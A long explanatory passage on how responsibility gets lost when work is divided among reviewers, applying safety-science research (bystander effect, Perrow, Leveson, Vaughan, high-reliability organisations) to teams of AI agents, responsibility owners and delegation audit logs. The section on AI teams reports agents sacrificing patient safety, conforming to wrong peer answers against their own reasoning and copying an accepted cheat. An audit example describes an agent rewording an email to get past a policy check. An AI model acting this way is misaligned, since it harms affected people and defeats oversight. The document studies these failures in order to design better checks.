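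Extra reviewers help a great deal if their misses are independent. If two reviewers each miss 10 per cent of faults independently, both will miss only 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 per cent. But a latent failure, such as a flawed set of instructions, can cause both to miss the same faults. If their misses are identical, the pair still misses 10 per cent and the second reviewer adds nothing. In general, if each reviewer misses a share *m* of faults and the correlation between their misses is *ρ*, the share missed by both is *m*² + *ρm*(1 − *m*). With individual miss rates of 10 per cent and a correlation of 0.5, that is 5.5 per cent.

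Splitting the work creates this kind of hole, because two reviewers of the same piece will both miss any fault that shows only in the whole. Reason's model therefore predicts that a second reviewer will help most if they see something the first did not, such as a neighbouring piece.

### When each checker does less

Reviewers may also check less carefully because they know others are checking the same work. If a lone reviewer would miss 10 per cent of faults, but each of two reviewers misses 32 per cent, together they still miss about 10 per cent, even if their errors are independent.

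The classic evidence for this sort of effect comes from a staged emergency in *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (Darley and Latané, 1968). Students sat in separate rooms and discussed college life over an intercom on which only one microphone worked at a time. One of the voices was a recording of someone who mentioned being prone to seizures and later appeared to have one. Some students believed that nobody else could hear the seizure, some that one other person could, and some that four others could. They could not find out what any other listeners were doing.

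The table covers the 52 women in the main comparison. The last column gives the chance that at least one of *n* people helps, calculated with Darley and Latané's formula, 1 − (1 − *P*)ⁿ, where *P* is each person's chance of helping.

| Others listening | Students | Reported it before the fit ended | Time to report | Chance that at least one would report it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13 | 85% | 52 seconds | 85% |
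| One | 26 | 62% | 93 seconds | 86% |
| Four | 13 | 31% | 166 seconds | 84% |

By the end of the fit, the victim was no more likely to get help from a group of five listeners than from one. In the first minute, the group was less likely to help. By 45 seconds, a single listener would have helped about half the time, and a group of five not at all.

The students who did nothing were still concerned. Many had trembling hands and asked whether the victim was all right. Students who thought others were listening said that this had not affected what they did, so asking reviewers whether they check less carefully when others are also checking may not reveal much.

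*The Bystander-Effect* (Fischer, Krueger and colleagues, 2011) reviews the many later studies and reports that people are less likely to help when others are present. The size of the effect varies. *The Psychologist* describes an experiment in which a man became violent towards a woman. When he was small, 50 per cent of people sitting alone went to help her, compared with 6 per cent of those who had company. When he was large, 44 per cent of those alone and 40 per cent of those with company helped. People seem to hesitate less when the danger is obvious.

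Security camera footage presents a more serious challenge. In *Would I be Helped?*, Philpot, Liebst and colleagues studied 219 public conflicts in Britain, the Netherlands and South Africa, from heated arguments to serious violence. At least one bystander stepped in to calm the conflict or help a victim in 90.9 per cent of them, and each extra bystander raised the odds of this by about 10 per cent. Company may still make individuals less likely to act, since an average of 16 bystanders were present and fewer than four intervened. The bystanders could also see the conflict and one another. A reviewer looking at a plausible form, with colleagues out of sight, is closer to the student at the intercom, although the reviewer has been given a job to do.

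Social loafing means putting less effort into a shared task than one would alone. In *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, Cymek (2024) had people search 320 images for rare targets, much as radiologists search mammograms. When two people inspected the images in turn and the second could not see the first one's marks, neither reduced their effort. Pairs found 71 per cent of the targets, while people working alone found 40 per cent.

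In a second experiment, the later inspectors saw marks they believed came from their partner. They spent 7.0 seconds on each image, compared with 8.9 for the first inspectors, though this was not significantly less than the 7.6 seconds lone inspectors spent. Pairs still found more than individuals. But Cymek also describes an earlier study of a simulated chemical plant, in which two people monitoring a system together made no more checks between them than one person did alone.

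A reliable machine can make the next person less attentive. In *Lean back or lean in?*, Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023) asked 42 students to look for defects on circuit boards, some alone and some after a robot had marked the defects it found. The robot marked 91 of 96 correctly and missed five near the end. Students who followed the robot found an average of 3.3 of those five, compared with 4.2 for students working alone. Both groups uncovered almost all of each board and did not rush, so a log of how long reviewers spent on each piece would not have revealed the problem.

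Hospitals often have two nurses check a drug before a patient receives it, but there is little evidence that this reduces errors. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (2019) reviewed 13 studies and rated three as good. One of the three found fewer errors with double-checking, another found no difference, and the third measured only whether nurses followed the rule. An older study, cited in *Oncology nurses' beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications*, found 2.12 errors per 1,000 drugs with two checkers and 2.98 with one. Its researchers doubted that such a small difference mattered clinically.

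One reason may be that the second check is rarely independent. In 2016, observers at a children's hospital in Sydney watched nurses give 5,140 doses of medication. Hospital policy required an independent double-check for 3,563 of them, but nurses did one for only 36. One nurse nearly always told the other something that the second nurse was supposed to work out, such as the name of the drug. Among the doses that required a double-check, the error rate was 72 per 100 with a double-check and 71 without. When the check was optional, the rate was 29 per 100 doses if nurses chose to do it and 37 if they didn't, perhaps because they used it when they felt unsure.

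Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, attribute skipped checks largely to interruptions, heavy workloads and the lack of a free colleague. They also note that two checkers may shift responsibility to each other, and that a junior nurse may hesitate to question a senior one. The Institute for Safe Medication Practices, in *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn’t Dissuade Providers From Using Them*, defends independent checks if hospitals use them judiciously. The Sydney figures include only 36 independent checks, too few to refute this.

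These findings support isolating reviewers in one respect. Hiding the first reviewer's verdict from the second keeps their judgements independent. A planner can do this and still show both reviewers the neighbouring pieces, without which they would share the same blind spot.

### Harm without a faulty part

Reason's picture suggests looking for a hole in each safeguard. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some systems will have accidents even if their parts and operators are good. He had studied the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where several small failures combined in a way the operators could not understand at the time.

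Perrow named two properties that make systems dangerous. In an interactively complex system, parts affect one another in unplanned ways that are hard to see. In a tightly coupled system, one event quickly triggers the next, leaving little chance to stop it. A university is complex but loosely coupled, so people usually have time to sort out problems. A system with both properties needs conflicting kinds of management. Unexpected interactions require people on the spot who can improvise, while tight coupling requires fast, strict obedience to central procedures.

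Perrow's theory predicts that piece-by-piece checking will do worst when pieces interact in unplanned ways and the effects are immediate. Suppose that in the housing-benefit renewal, closing a file immediately stops the rent payment, and the landlord's software then issues a notice to leave. The tenant would have little time to appeal. If the city instead waited 30 days before stopping payments, the letter and the form would still clash, but staff could learn of the problem from complaints before anyone lost money. Perrow also warned that extra safety devices can create new interactions, so adding more reviewers and automatic tests is not always an improvement.

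In *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), the engineer Nancy Leveson treats safety as a problem of control and argues that accidents happen when nobody enforces the limits that a system must stay within. To enforce a limit, a person or a program needs a way to act, feedback about the results, and a sufficiently accurate picture of the process. One of her examples is the Mars Polar Lander, which NASA lost in 1999, probably because its legs produced a brief false signal as they unfolded, which the software registered as a landing and responded to by shutting down the engines. Leveson holds that both the legs and the software had met their requirements.

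By this account, the city needs someone whose job is to ensure that no entitled tenant loses the benefit through paperwork. That person would need figures on why files were closed and the authority to pause closures. The three reviewers had neither, so better reviewers in the same positions could not have done this job. Leveson's method also has planners ask beforehand what happens if an action comes too early, too late, when it should not, or not at all. Asking whether an incomplete file could be closed too early raises the question of how long a complete one takes to prepare, and so can reveal the danger in a step that seems harmless.

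### How warnings lose their force

So far the danger has been present from the start. An arrangement that begins safely can also become dangerous by small steps.

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan described how engineers and managers came to accept damage to the shuttle's seals. When they first found unexpected damage, they analysed it and decided that the risk was acceptable. A safe flight seemed to confirm this, and they began to regard the damage as normal. The next, slightly worse result then looked like a small departure from experience. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance, and it could happen to people who followed the rules and believed they were being careful.

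Vaughan's other idea, structural secrecy, is that an organisation's structure can keep information from its members. Specialists know different things, and reports become shorter as they move up the hierarchy. People at the top may then lack a vital fact even though nobody concealed it.

The two ideas have opposite implications for isolating reviewers. A reviewer who starts afresh with each piece cannot get used to a recurring warning, but also cannot notice that it recurs. Precedents may also survive outside a reviewer's memory. If a reviewer at the water plant once allows a change slightly above the threshold, and the planner adds that approval to the examples for later reviewers, the exception can become the standard without anyone deciding to raise the threshold.

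The Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen thought ordinary pressure was enough to explain why organisations move towards accidents. In *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society* (1997), he described an organisation as working inside three boundaries, beyond which it goes bankrupt, exhausts its staff or has accidents. Managers push the work away from bankruptcy, and workers push it away from exhaustion. Both pressures tend to move it towards the accident boundary, and people often don't know exactly where that boundary is.

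Rasmussen gave the example of the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise, which capsized outside the Belgian port of Zeebrugge in 1987 after sailing with its bow doors open, killing 193 people. Decisions about the ship's design, the harbour, the loading and the timetable all contributed to the disaster. Different people made these decisions, each with sensible aims for their own part of the work, but they did not see how the decisions fitted together.

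Several layers of safety can speed up the drift, because dropping one layer usually has no visible effect. Suppose an AI system makes a harmful mistake in one piece out of 100, and two independent reviewers each catch 90 per cent of these mistakes. A team that approves 500 pieces a month will let one mistake through about every 20 months. If one reviewer stops reading, that rises to one every two months. For several weeks, the team may notice only that its work goes faster. Rasmussen's account therefore predicts that a scheme which passes its first trial will weaken as people enlarge the pieces, shorten the reviews and approve more by default.

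### Divided work that stays safe

Some organisations divide dangerous work among thousands of people yet rarely have serious accidents. Starting in the 1980s, a group at the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, studied aircraft carriers and air traffic control to find out why. They called such organisations "high-reliability organisations".

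On an aircraft carrier, crews launch and land jets on a short, crowded deck, and many of the sailors are young and soon move on. Their jobs are narrow, but many people listen to the same communication channels and can correct a mistake they overhear. In *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (1987), Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts reported that even the lowest-ranking sailor on deck could halt flight operations without asking a superior. The sailor would not be punished for being wrong and might be praised publicly for being right. Karl Weick and Roberts later used the phrase "heedful interrelating" for the way crew members do their own jobs while paying attention to how these fit into the whole.

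Air traffic controllers divide the sky into sectors, much as a planner divides a task. But when an aircraft is about to cross a boundary, one controller hands it over and the next has to accept it, so someone is always responsible for it. La Porte and Paula Consolini (1991) described how colleagues gathered around a controller whose traffic had become heavy, to watch for trouble and offer help.

An organisation can therefore be safe even when its members have narrow jobs. These workers have a shared picture of the operation, quick feedback, and permission to interrupt it, all of which isolated reviewers lack. Permission is easy to supply, since a planner can give every reviewer a way to stop a release, but it achieves little alone. The reviewer of the housing-benefit form, for example, could have refused it but had no reason to. Reviewers still need permission, because without it they may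 be unable to act on a danger they have seen, as happened when Thiokol's engineers could not stop the launch.

The comparison has limits. Carrier crews and controllers repeat similar operations thousands of times and train for them together, while an AI system may produce a hospital plan unlike any seen before. The organisations the Berkeley group studied also spent heavily on safety, whereas a company that splits up AI work to save reviewers' time may not want several people listening in on every decision.

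### Hindsight and testing

Anyone who explains an accident already knows how it ended. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people accounts of past events and told some of them an outcome, which was not always the true one. Those people judged the outcome they were given more likely than people who had not been told one, and were largely unaware that knowing it had influenced them. An investigator who knows that a ferry sank will find its open doors more conspicuous than the crew did. A danger that members "could have seen" may have been one of hundreds of details that looked equally worrying at the time.

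Vaughan tried to avoid hindsight bias by reconstructing, in order, what the shuttle engineers knew at each stage. The Berkeley researchers avoided it by watching organisations at work before any disaster. But safe organisations also have gaps in their defences, production pressure and unread reports, and neither approach resolves this difficulty. Without comparing safe organisations with ones that failed, we cannot tell how much these conditions raise the risk.

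Critics also complain that the theories are too flexible. We can describe almost any accident as holes lining up, and can call a system complex once it has surprised us. The sociologist Andrew Hopkins argued in 1999 that Perrow's main terms were too vague to measure and that his theory applied to very few accidents. Perrow himself accepted that most accidents, including Challenger, were of a more ordinary kind. A high-reliability organisation's long safe record may partly reflect luck, and if the organisation fails, a defender of the theory can always say it was not highly reliable after all.

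*A review of accident models and incident analysis techniques* warns that the assumptions behind an accident model affect how people analyse an incident, and so what they find. *Preventing slips, overruns, and cancellations* reports that accident investigations in different industries have revealed similar causes. This may be because organisations fail in similar ways, or because investigators look for the same things.

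Still, evidence can sometimes help to resolve disagreements between the theories. The political scientist Scott Sagan, in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), compared Perrow's pessimism with the Berkeley group's optimism by studying American nuclear weapons. He found many near misses, some of which safeguards had helped to cause, even though the weapons' safety record should have favoured the optimists. In 1968, for example, an armed bomber crashed near an early-warning radar base in Greenland. It had been circling there partly so that its crew could confirm whether an attack had destroyed the base if the base fell silent. If its bombs had exploded, this safeguard could have produced the same signal as an attack.

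Leveson and colleagues replied to both sides in 2009. They pointed out that air traffic control's good record does not refute Perrow, because keeping aircraft far apart makes the system loosely coupled. Historical cases rarely settle such disputes because nobody can rerun them with one thing changed, but researchers can do this with teams of AI agents.

### Tests with AI teams

The most directly tested prediction is that people in groups take less responsibility. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) tested it on Claude models, which were asked to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Either one agent did the whole job or a manager agent split it among eight others. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 per cent of cases while keeping the average cost to $1,000 per patient.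 It could not do both, so the agents had to choose between catching enough cases and staying within the cost limit.

Teams gave up more safety than lone agents did. With the most capable model, Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases the program caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams than for lone agents. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6, and five points or less for two weaker models.

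Srinivasan and colleagues then had another model read the transcripts. Agents in teams less often tested the complete program or discovered that it would miss patients, and when they did discover the problem, they less often tried to fix it. Across all the models, lone agents had a 24-point advantage. Adjusting for whether any agent had tested the program and found the harm reduced this to 17 points, and adjusting for whether any agent had tried to fix it reduced it to 4. Teams seem to have done worse partly because they missed the harm, but more because they didn't act on it. This split is rough, because agents can't fix what they haven't found and because the model that labelled the transcripts had access to each program's results.

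Adding reviewers did not reliably help. Srinivasan and colleagues tested separate reviewers, peer review among the agents, and review by the manager, each with and without instructions to consider the safety of the whole. The most dependable remedy combined a written safety specification with one agent that was responsible for overall safety and could change any file. This fits the research on aircraft carriers, where people have both a view of the whole and the authority to act.

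The gaps were smaller, at 3 to 17 points, on a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation. On that task, whether agents tested, discovered and fixed problems consistently explained part of the gap for only one model. The explanation therefore has good support on the first task but weak support on the second, and only for models from one company.

Shehata and Li (2026), in *The Bystander Effect in Multi-Agent Reasoning*, tested something closer to peer pressure than to the bystander effect. They told models that other AI systems had already reached an answer, which was always wrong. With two such peers, GPT-5.4's accuracy on one set of questions fell from 100 to 43 per cent, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 never adopted the wrong answer. In one setting, the model's private reasoning was valid 68 per cent of the time, but its final answer was right only 23 per cent of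 the time. Someone who saw only the final answers would mistake cases of valid reasoning followed by a wrong answer for failures to notice the fault. Shehata and Li acknowledge that their design cannot separate reduced responsibility from conformity, but their results are another reason to hide one reviewer's verdict from the next.

Two other predictions have indirect support. When paddo had a different model recheck changes that Claude had passed, the second model found serious bugs, as we would expect if reviewers of the same kind miss the same problems. Vaid found that agents copied a cheat once the record showed that it had been accepted. This resembles the normalisation of deviance, though it happened within single projects rather than over years.

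The predictions from Perrow and Leveson remain largely untested for this kind of oversight. Researchers could give teams the same split task with and without a delay before changes take effect, or ask planners to apply Leveson's questions before dividing the task, and count the harms that get through. Testing Rasmussen's prediction would take many months, because researchers would need to see whether reviewers who read every piece at first continue to do so.

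## Giving someone responsibility for the whole

When Srinivasan and colleagues tested teams of AI agents, the most dependable remedy was to combine a written safety specification with one agent responsible for overall safety. Political theorists and philosophers of engineering have proposed similar roles for people. Such a role can fill a gap in the chain of planner, reviewers and integrator, but it can also give everyone else a convenient person to blame.

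### Overseers who answer for the structure

Thompson traces many disasters to defects in an organisation's structure. Looking for the people who designed that structure leads back to the problem of many hands, because many people shaped it over many years and some have since left. The people who knew about a defect were sometimes not the people with the power to fix it.

Thompson therefore proposes what he calls prospective design responsibility, in which an organisation names specific people to oversee its structure. They monitor how it divides work and authority, and they correct defects or recommend corrections. If they neglect this job and a disaster follows, we know whom to blame, even if the disaster resulted from many people's actions. Thompson thinks this requires new offices, not just extra duties in existing jobs. He admits that it is ironic to answer the problem of many hands by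 adding more hands, but these people would have precise duties and would do nothing except oversee.

An overseer of the housing-benefit renewal could have seen from the plan, without reading the letter or the form, that nobody had the job of finding out what would happen to tenants. An overseer who saw this and let the release go ahead would be to blame for the missing check, and so would one who never looked at the plan. We would not have to show that either could have predicted the clash between the deadline and the certificate.

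Thompson wants overseers to be independent and knowledgeable. Overseers who are free from pressure cannot use compulsion as an excuse, and those who know the organisation well can seldom plead ignorance, the only other excuse he recognises.

It is hard for an overseer to be both independent and well informed. Overseers have to recognise harmful patterns before they cause trouble, and they learn to do this largely by spending years inside the organisation and having friends there who pass on information. In an AI company, the engineers who work with a planner model every day probably know best what it tends to leave out, but they also want the model to succeed. An outsider could have full access to the records and still not know what to look for.

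Thompson draws practical lessons from official inquiries such as the 9/11 Commission. Because the Commission declined to name individuals, it was hard to separate bad decisions from bad structures. For example, the White House counterterrorism adviser Richard Clarke had less direct access to the president under George W. Bush than under Bill Clinton. If this was one official's misjudgement, replacing the official might be enough, but if the structure of the White House was at fault, someone would have to redesign Clarke's office.

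The Commission proposed a single director to coordinate American intelligence, but the director never received the authority over budgets and staff that the job required. A company would repeat this mistake if it made someone responsible for a whole AI-written program but let other managers decide who worked on it and when to release it.

In 2010, an explosion on a drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico killed 11 workers and caused an enormous oil spill. The agency that regulated offshore drilling also had the job of promoting it. Thompson thinks promotion would probably have overshadowed safety even without the corruption at the agency. The government later split the agency into three. An integrator who has to meet a release date and also look for harm faces a similar conflict, so an organisation should have someone else look for harm.

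Experts on an industry tend to share its outlook, and dividing an agency does not change that. The commission on the oil spill therefore suggested adding a council of citizens, who would be more willing to challenge the experts. A council of tenants might have caught the fault in the housing-benefit renewal if the city had shown them the letter and the form together. People who have asked an employer for a certificate know how long it takes.

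The financial crisis that began in 2007 involved rating agencies that banks chose and paid to rate their securities. An agency that gave poor ratings could lose its clients. The US Senate approved a plan for an independent board to assign a rating agency to each new issue of certain securities, but Congress dropped the plan from the final law. AI teams have a similar conflict of interest if they choose the model that reviews their work, since they may pick whichever one approves the most.

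Thompson likes the board for another reason. If overseers merely repeat the work of the people below them, someone has to oversee the overseers, and so on without end. The board would do a different job from the agencies, choosing them by their competence and past performance rather than rating securities itself.

### Three grounds for giving someone a duty

Organisations also have to divide duties among people who are already involved. Doorn distinguishes between merit, rights and consequences as grounds for holding someone responsible. These grounds lead to different answers about who in the chain should look for emergent harm.

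If we assign responsibility by merit, we hold people responsible only if they deserve it. They must meet the usual conditions of causation, knowledge and freedom, and must also have acted intentionally and broken a norm. We apply this test after the fact, but the norm is often a duty to take reasonable care, which applies beforehand. Doorn suggests asking independent peers whether they would have foreseen the harm. By that standard, the planner of the housing-benefit renewal has a duty to look for conflicts between documents, but the reviewer of the form does not.

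If a clash is so unusual that no competent planner would expect it, nobody has a duty to look for it. Worse, people can escape blame by not investigating. Doorn found this problem in the wastewater reactor case, where nobody had studied the emissions, so nobody knew enough to meet the usual conditions for blame. Doorn suspects that such ignorance can be wilful and therefore blameworthy, but it is still unclear who should have investigated.

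Under a rights-based approach, the tenants have a right not to suffer from other people's actions, so whoever causes them a loss must make up for it, even without being at fault. The approach also requires people's consent before they are exposed to any risk of irreversible harm. The city would owe the tenants their lost benefit and compensation for any further damage. This gives the city a good reason to look for emergent harm but does not settle who in the chain should look for it.

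Doorn also objects that compensation does little to improve the technology itself, that the prospect of unlimited claims may discourage organisations from trying anything new, and that if everyone at risk has to consent, one person can veto a project that would help thousands.

Under a consequentialist approach, the duty should go to whoever is most likely to prevent the harm, given their abilities, power and resources. In the housing-benefit case that is probably the integrator, who has all the pieces. Doorn thinks this approach suits engineering best because it leads people to improve the design, but also thinks fairness must be considered. If consequences were the only test, the most capable and conscientious person in a team could end up with everyone's duties.

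Fairness and completeness can therefore conflict. If we give each person in the chain only the duties we can fairly expect of them, some duties may be left with no one. We cannot fairly expect reviewers to compare documents they have not seen, or an integrator whose job is testing software to read a letter for its meaning. If the planner also took the usual precautions, nobody is responsible for finding out whether tenants can get the certificate in time.

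We can instead list everything that needs doing and assign each item to someone. This covers every task, but it may burden someone unfairly, for example by giving an integrator one day to look for every kind of harm.

An organisation can reduce this conflict by changing what it is fair to expect. For example, if the planner gives the form's reviewer the letter and an extra hour, it becomes reasonable to expect the reviewer to notice the deadline. The review takes longer and the reviewer is less isolated, but the check is more complete and the organisation does not have to treat anyone unfairly.

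### Negotiating who does what

People who work together may disagree about what makes someone responsible. Doorn (2010), in *A procedural approach to distributing responsibilities in R&D networks*, adapts an idea from the political philosopher John Rawls, who asked how people with different moral views could agree on fair institutions. Colleagues need not settle their disagreement as long as each can accept the division of duties for their own reasons. Everyone with a reasonable stake should have a say, and an agreement does not count if some people accept it only because others have power over them.

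Doorn tried this approach in September 2008 with eight professionals, including water specialists, experts in public management and a representative of the Dutch engineers' institute. They watched most of a film about Gilbane, a fictional town that sells dried sludge from its wastewater to farmers as fertiliser. In the film, a junior engineer at a local chip maker uses a new, more sensitive test and finds that the company's waste sometimes contains slightly more arsenic and lead than the town allows, but the managers don't want to tell the town.

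The company then signs a contract that will increase its production and its discharge of both metals fivefold. This is legal because the town limits only the concentration of the metals, not the total amount. The rules allow a harmful total to build up from discharges that each pass the test, as at the water plant.

The participants scored how responsible each person or group was for each task on a list, from 0 (not at all) to 4 (fully). The scores covered only forward-looking responsibility. The participants then discussed what makes someone responsible, heard a short explanation of philosophers' answers, debated some of the pairings of task and person or group they disagreed on most, and voted again. They voted and commented anonymously by computer. The table shows the median scores for six of the disputed pairings.

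| Task | Person or group | First vote | Second vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improving the official test | Junior engineer | 3 | 1 |
| Improving the official test | Environmental manager | 1.5 | 2 |
| Improving the official test | Plant manager | 0.5 | 2 |
| Improving the official test | Outside consultant | 0.5 | 0 |
| Improving the official test | Local water authority | 2 | 1.5 |
| Telling the authorities about the test's flaws | Plant manager | 3.5 | 4 |

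The discussion brought participants close to agreement that the plant manager was responsible for telling the authorities. Two had first given the manager no responsibility for this, but in the second vote all eight gave a score of 3 or 4. The discussion also led participants to hold the junior engineer less responsible for improving the test. Five had considered the engineer at least largely responsible, and afterwards only one did. The four who debated this point changed their scores more than the four who did not.

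But nobody clearly took over the engineer's duty. After the second vote, none of the five candidates in the table had a median score above 2 ("partly responsible"). Participants split on the plant manager, with four giving a score of 3 and four giving 0 or 1. They may have agreed on someone outside the disputed pairings, such as a national agency. If not, they had made the division of responsibility fairer to the engineer but left nobody to improve the test.

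This fits how most of them approached the exercise. Only two of the eight started mainly from the list of tasks and looked for someone to do each one. Most of the others started from the people and asked what was reasonable to expect of them. One participant objected that the argument about better tests was a distraction, because the existing tests already showed contamination.

The exercise was limited to eight people and an invented case in which they had nothing to lose and lacked many of the technical and legal details. Several said that the session had mainly clarified terms, so some of the new scores may reflect a better understanding of the question. The session combined the debate with the philosophical explanation and had no comparison group, so we cannot tell which of them changed people's minds. The participants did not reach a consensus.

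Doorn later used a similar method in a real project, where companies, universities and research institutes were developing sensors to monitor people with a chronic lung disease at home. Interviews with 13 of the partners' representatives produced a list of eight moral issues, such as how secure the system had to be, who could see the data, and whether patients would be able and willing to use it. In a workshop, eight participants assigned these issues to project activities instead of named colleagues, to keep the discussion from becoming personal. They could also place an issue outside the project.

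At first, the participants' answers were scattered, and some thought most of the issues were not the project's concern. After a discussion, they placed most of the issues within the project and assigned more of them to its managers and clinical partners. Soon afterwards, the project held a meeting to plan the clinical tests in more detail. This is better evidence than the Gilbane votes because people changed their plans as well as their scores.

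The participants still disagreed about what they had decided. Some thought ethics was everyone's job, while others thought the managers or clinical partners had to coordinate it. Doorn acknowledges that another kind of workshop might have worked as well, and that having an ethicist at project meetings probably affected the researchers. Participants also remarked that the project had not involved patients much, and it is easier to agree on a division of duties without the people who would be harmed by its gaps.

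A team that splits up AI work could hold such a meeting before the planner isolates the reviewers. The team should work from a list of the ways the finished result could harm people, since the Gilbane participants might have noticed that nobody was responsible for the test if they had gone through the tasks one by one. Any duty that nobody can fairly take should go to the managers, who can hire someone, allow more time or abandon the project. A team that releases changes every day could not meet about each one, but it could agree on standing roles and revise them after a failure.

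Such a meeting may leave too many issues to the integrator. In the monitoring project, participants tended to assign issues to the clinical tests, where the other activities were supposed to come together. Those tests are a sensible place to notice how pieces interact, but by then changing the design may be expensive.

### Whether the owner becomes a scapegoat

An organisation could make one person, the owner, responsible for ensuring that the combined result does no harm. The owner examines the output of the work, whereas Thompson's overseer watches its structure. The obvious objection is that everyone else will then be able to blame the owner.

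In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish explains the term that Passi and Singh apply to users of AI agents. A car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash, whereas a human operator who takes the blame for a failure protects the automated system and its makers. In the Three Mile Island accident, one of Elish's cases, a light in the control room suggested that an important valve had closed. The light showed only that the system had sent the signal to close the valve, which was in fact stuck open.

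A person can be in a moral crumple zone and still be at fault. In 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona. The safety driver, whose job was to take over if the software failed, had been looking at a phone and later pleaded guilty to endangerment. Federal investigators also criticised Uber, which had cut the crew of each test car from two to one and supervised its drivers poorly. Prosecutors did not charge the company. The driver deserved some blame, but so did the people who chose to rely on one easily distracted person as the last safeguard.

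The objection is therefore strong when an organisation adds an owner and changes nothing else. If a company asks someone to approve a million-line program that they have no time to understand and no power to delay, their signature protects almost no one except the company. America's director of national intelligence was in a similar position.

If no one is named as the owner, people may still blame whoever was closest to the failure. In the housing-benefit case, this could easily be the clerk who closed the tenants' files. An owner chosen in advance can at least negotiate the terms of the job or turn it down.

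*Resolving responsibility gaps for lethal autonomous weapon systems* defends such assignments in another field. It argues that institutions should assign responsibility to individuals, much as they distribute other benefits and burdens, and that a person is responsible when the institution has assigned it fairly. A reasonable test of fairness is whether a competent person in the owner's position would have had a real chance of finding and stopping the harm. If not, the responsibility stays with the managers who created the position.

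### What the owner would need

The Gilbane participants came up with a similar standard. All eight thought people must have knowledge, competence, freedom and an opportunity to act before anyone can hold them responsible. Six also required favourable circumstances, such as enough money and support from senior managers.

The owner of the housing-benefit renewal would need the authority to stop the release, have the planner recombine pieces, and send any piece back for changes. The power to object is not enough, as the engineers at Thiokol discovered. The owner should also be able to pause the closing of files after the release, because some harms appear only then. The owner should not report to whoever is in charge of meeting the release date, and the owner's pay should not depend on meeting it. A second person with the same power to stop a release would provide what Mohsen and Naumov call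 two-oversight, though each might come to rely on the other to catch problems.

The owner would also need access to every piece, the reasons for the split, and a list of what each check did and did not cover. Reviewers should send their doubts directly to the owner, because an integrator might leave them out of a summary. After the release, the owner would need figures on how many files the city had closed and why, and some contact with the tenants.

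Time is the hardest thing to provide. At the pace of OpenAI's programming team, an owner comparing each day's ten changes with 1,500 earlier ones would have to make 15,000 comparisons in an eight-hour day, with less than two seconds for each.

AI models could do much of this searching, but someone would still have to decide which kinds of harm to look for and test how often the models miss them. If models can't be blamed, a person also has to answer for relying on them. That is fair only if the person has time to study samples of the models' work, including some with deliberately planted faults.

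If there is too much work to examine properly, the owner should be able to slow it down or reduce the amount. They should also be able to state in writing which effects nobody has checked, much as Missouri's engineers could disclaim responsibility for particular documents. A manager who releases the work anyway is then responsible for that decision. This only works if owners can refuse to vouch for a result without losing their jobs.

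## Records, delegation rules and legal duties for AI agents

Whoever is responsible for a finished result needs to know who asked for what and who checked it. AI agents often leave no record of this when they pass work to one another.

### Where the record of a request breaks

Suppose a caseworker in a city's housing office asks a coordinating agent to remind tenants whose benefit files are incomplete. As planner, the coordinating agent sets a deadline of ten days from the date on the letter and gives the job to a sub-agent. The sub-agent finds the tenants in a database, writes the letters, asks a supervisor to approve them, and then sends them through an outside mailing service. Several tenants complain that their letters arrived only two days before the deadline, and the city tries to find out why.

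The audit trail first breaks when the coordinating agent rewrites the caseworker's request as instructions for the sub-agent. The database log records that the sub-agent ran a search, but not on whose behalf.

The approval log shows that the supervisor approved the letters at the sub-agent's request, but may leave out what happened earlier. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent whose first email fails a policy check. The agent rewords it, and a person approves the second version. Someone who sees only the approved email cannot tell whether the agent fixed the problem or found a way around the rule.

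At the mailing service, the sub-agent logs in with an account that several departments share. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for Australia's industry department, lists shared accounts as one way an organisation can lose track of who is responsible for an agent. Other ways are letting one agent serve several people without recording whom each task was for, and never connecting agents to their owners in the organisation's identity system. Reid and colleagues say the technology to fix all of these problems already exists.

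Nian and colleagues propose two measures of how well an auditor can trace actions back through a chain of delegation. Attribution completeness is the share of relevant actions that the auditor can trace from whoever carried them out back to the person who made the original request. Chain depth is the average number of participants the auditor can identify per action, counting back from whoever carried it out and stopping at the first gap.

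| Action | Full chain | Participants in the chain | Participants the logs reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assigning the job | Coordinating agent, caseworker | 2 | 2 |
| Searching the database | Sub-agent, coordinating agent, caseworker | 3 | 1 |
| Approving the letters | Supervisor, sub-agent, coordinating agent, caseworker | 4 | 2 |
| Sending the letters | Mailing service, sub-agent, coordinating agent, caseworker | 4 | 1 |

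Only the first of the four chains is complete, so attribution completeness is 1/4 = 0.25. Chain depth is (2 + 1 + 2 + 1)/4 = 1.5, compared with (2 + 3 + 4 + 4)/4 = 3.25 for a perfect record. If the coordinating agent numbered the request, and every log recorded that number and who had passed the work on, completeness would rise to 1 and depth to 3.25.

The city needs to measure both depth and completeness. An auditor who can identify nine of the ten participants in a long chain adds nine to the total for depth, but may still not know who made the request. Nian and colleagues therefore use completeness rather than depth to decide whether an audit is possible. They let each organisation set the minimum completeness but give no guidance on how to set it.

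More logging does not help if the logs still omit a fact needed to check compliance. Suppose the city requires a supervisor to approve every letter before it goes out, but the logs do not record which letters each approval covered. Nobody can then tell from the logs whether the city followed its rule.

### What each entry should contain

In *SARC*, Besanson (2026) proposes a design for controlling agents while they work, in which every action carries a record with six fields. The table shows the completed fields for sending the letters.

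| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| People and agents in the chain | Caseworker, coordinating agent, sub-agent |
| Agent that chose the action | Coordinating agent |
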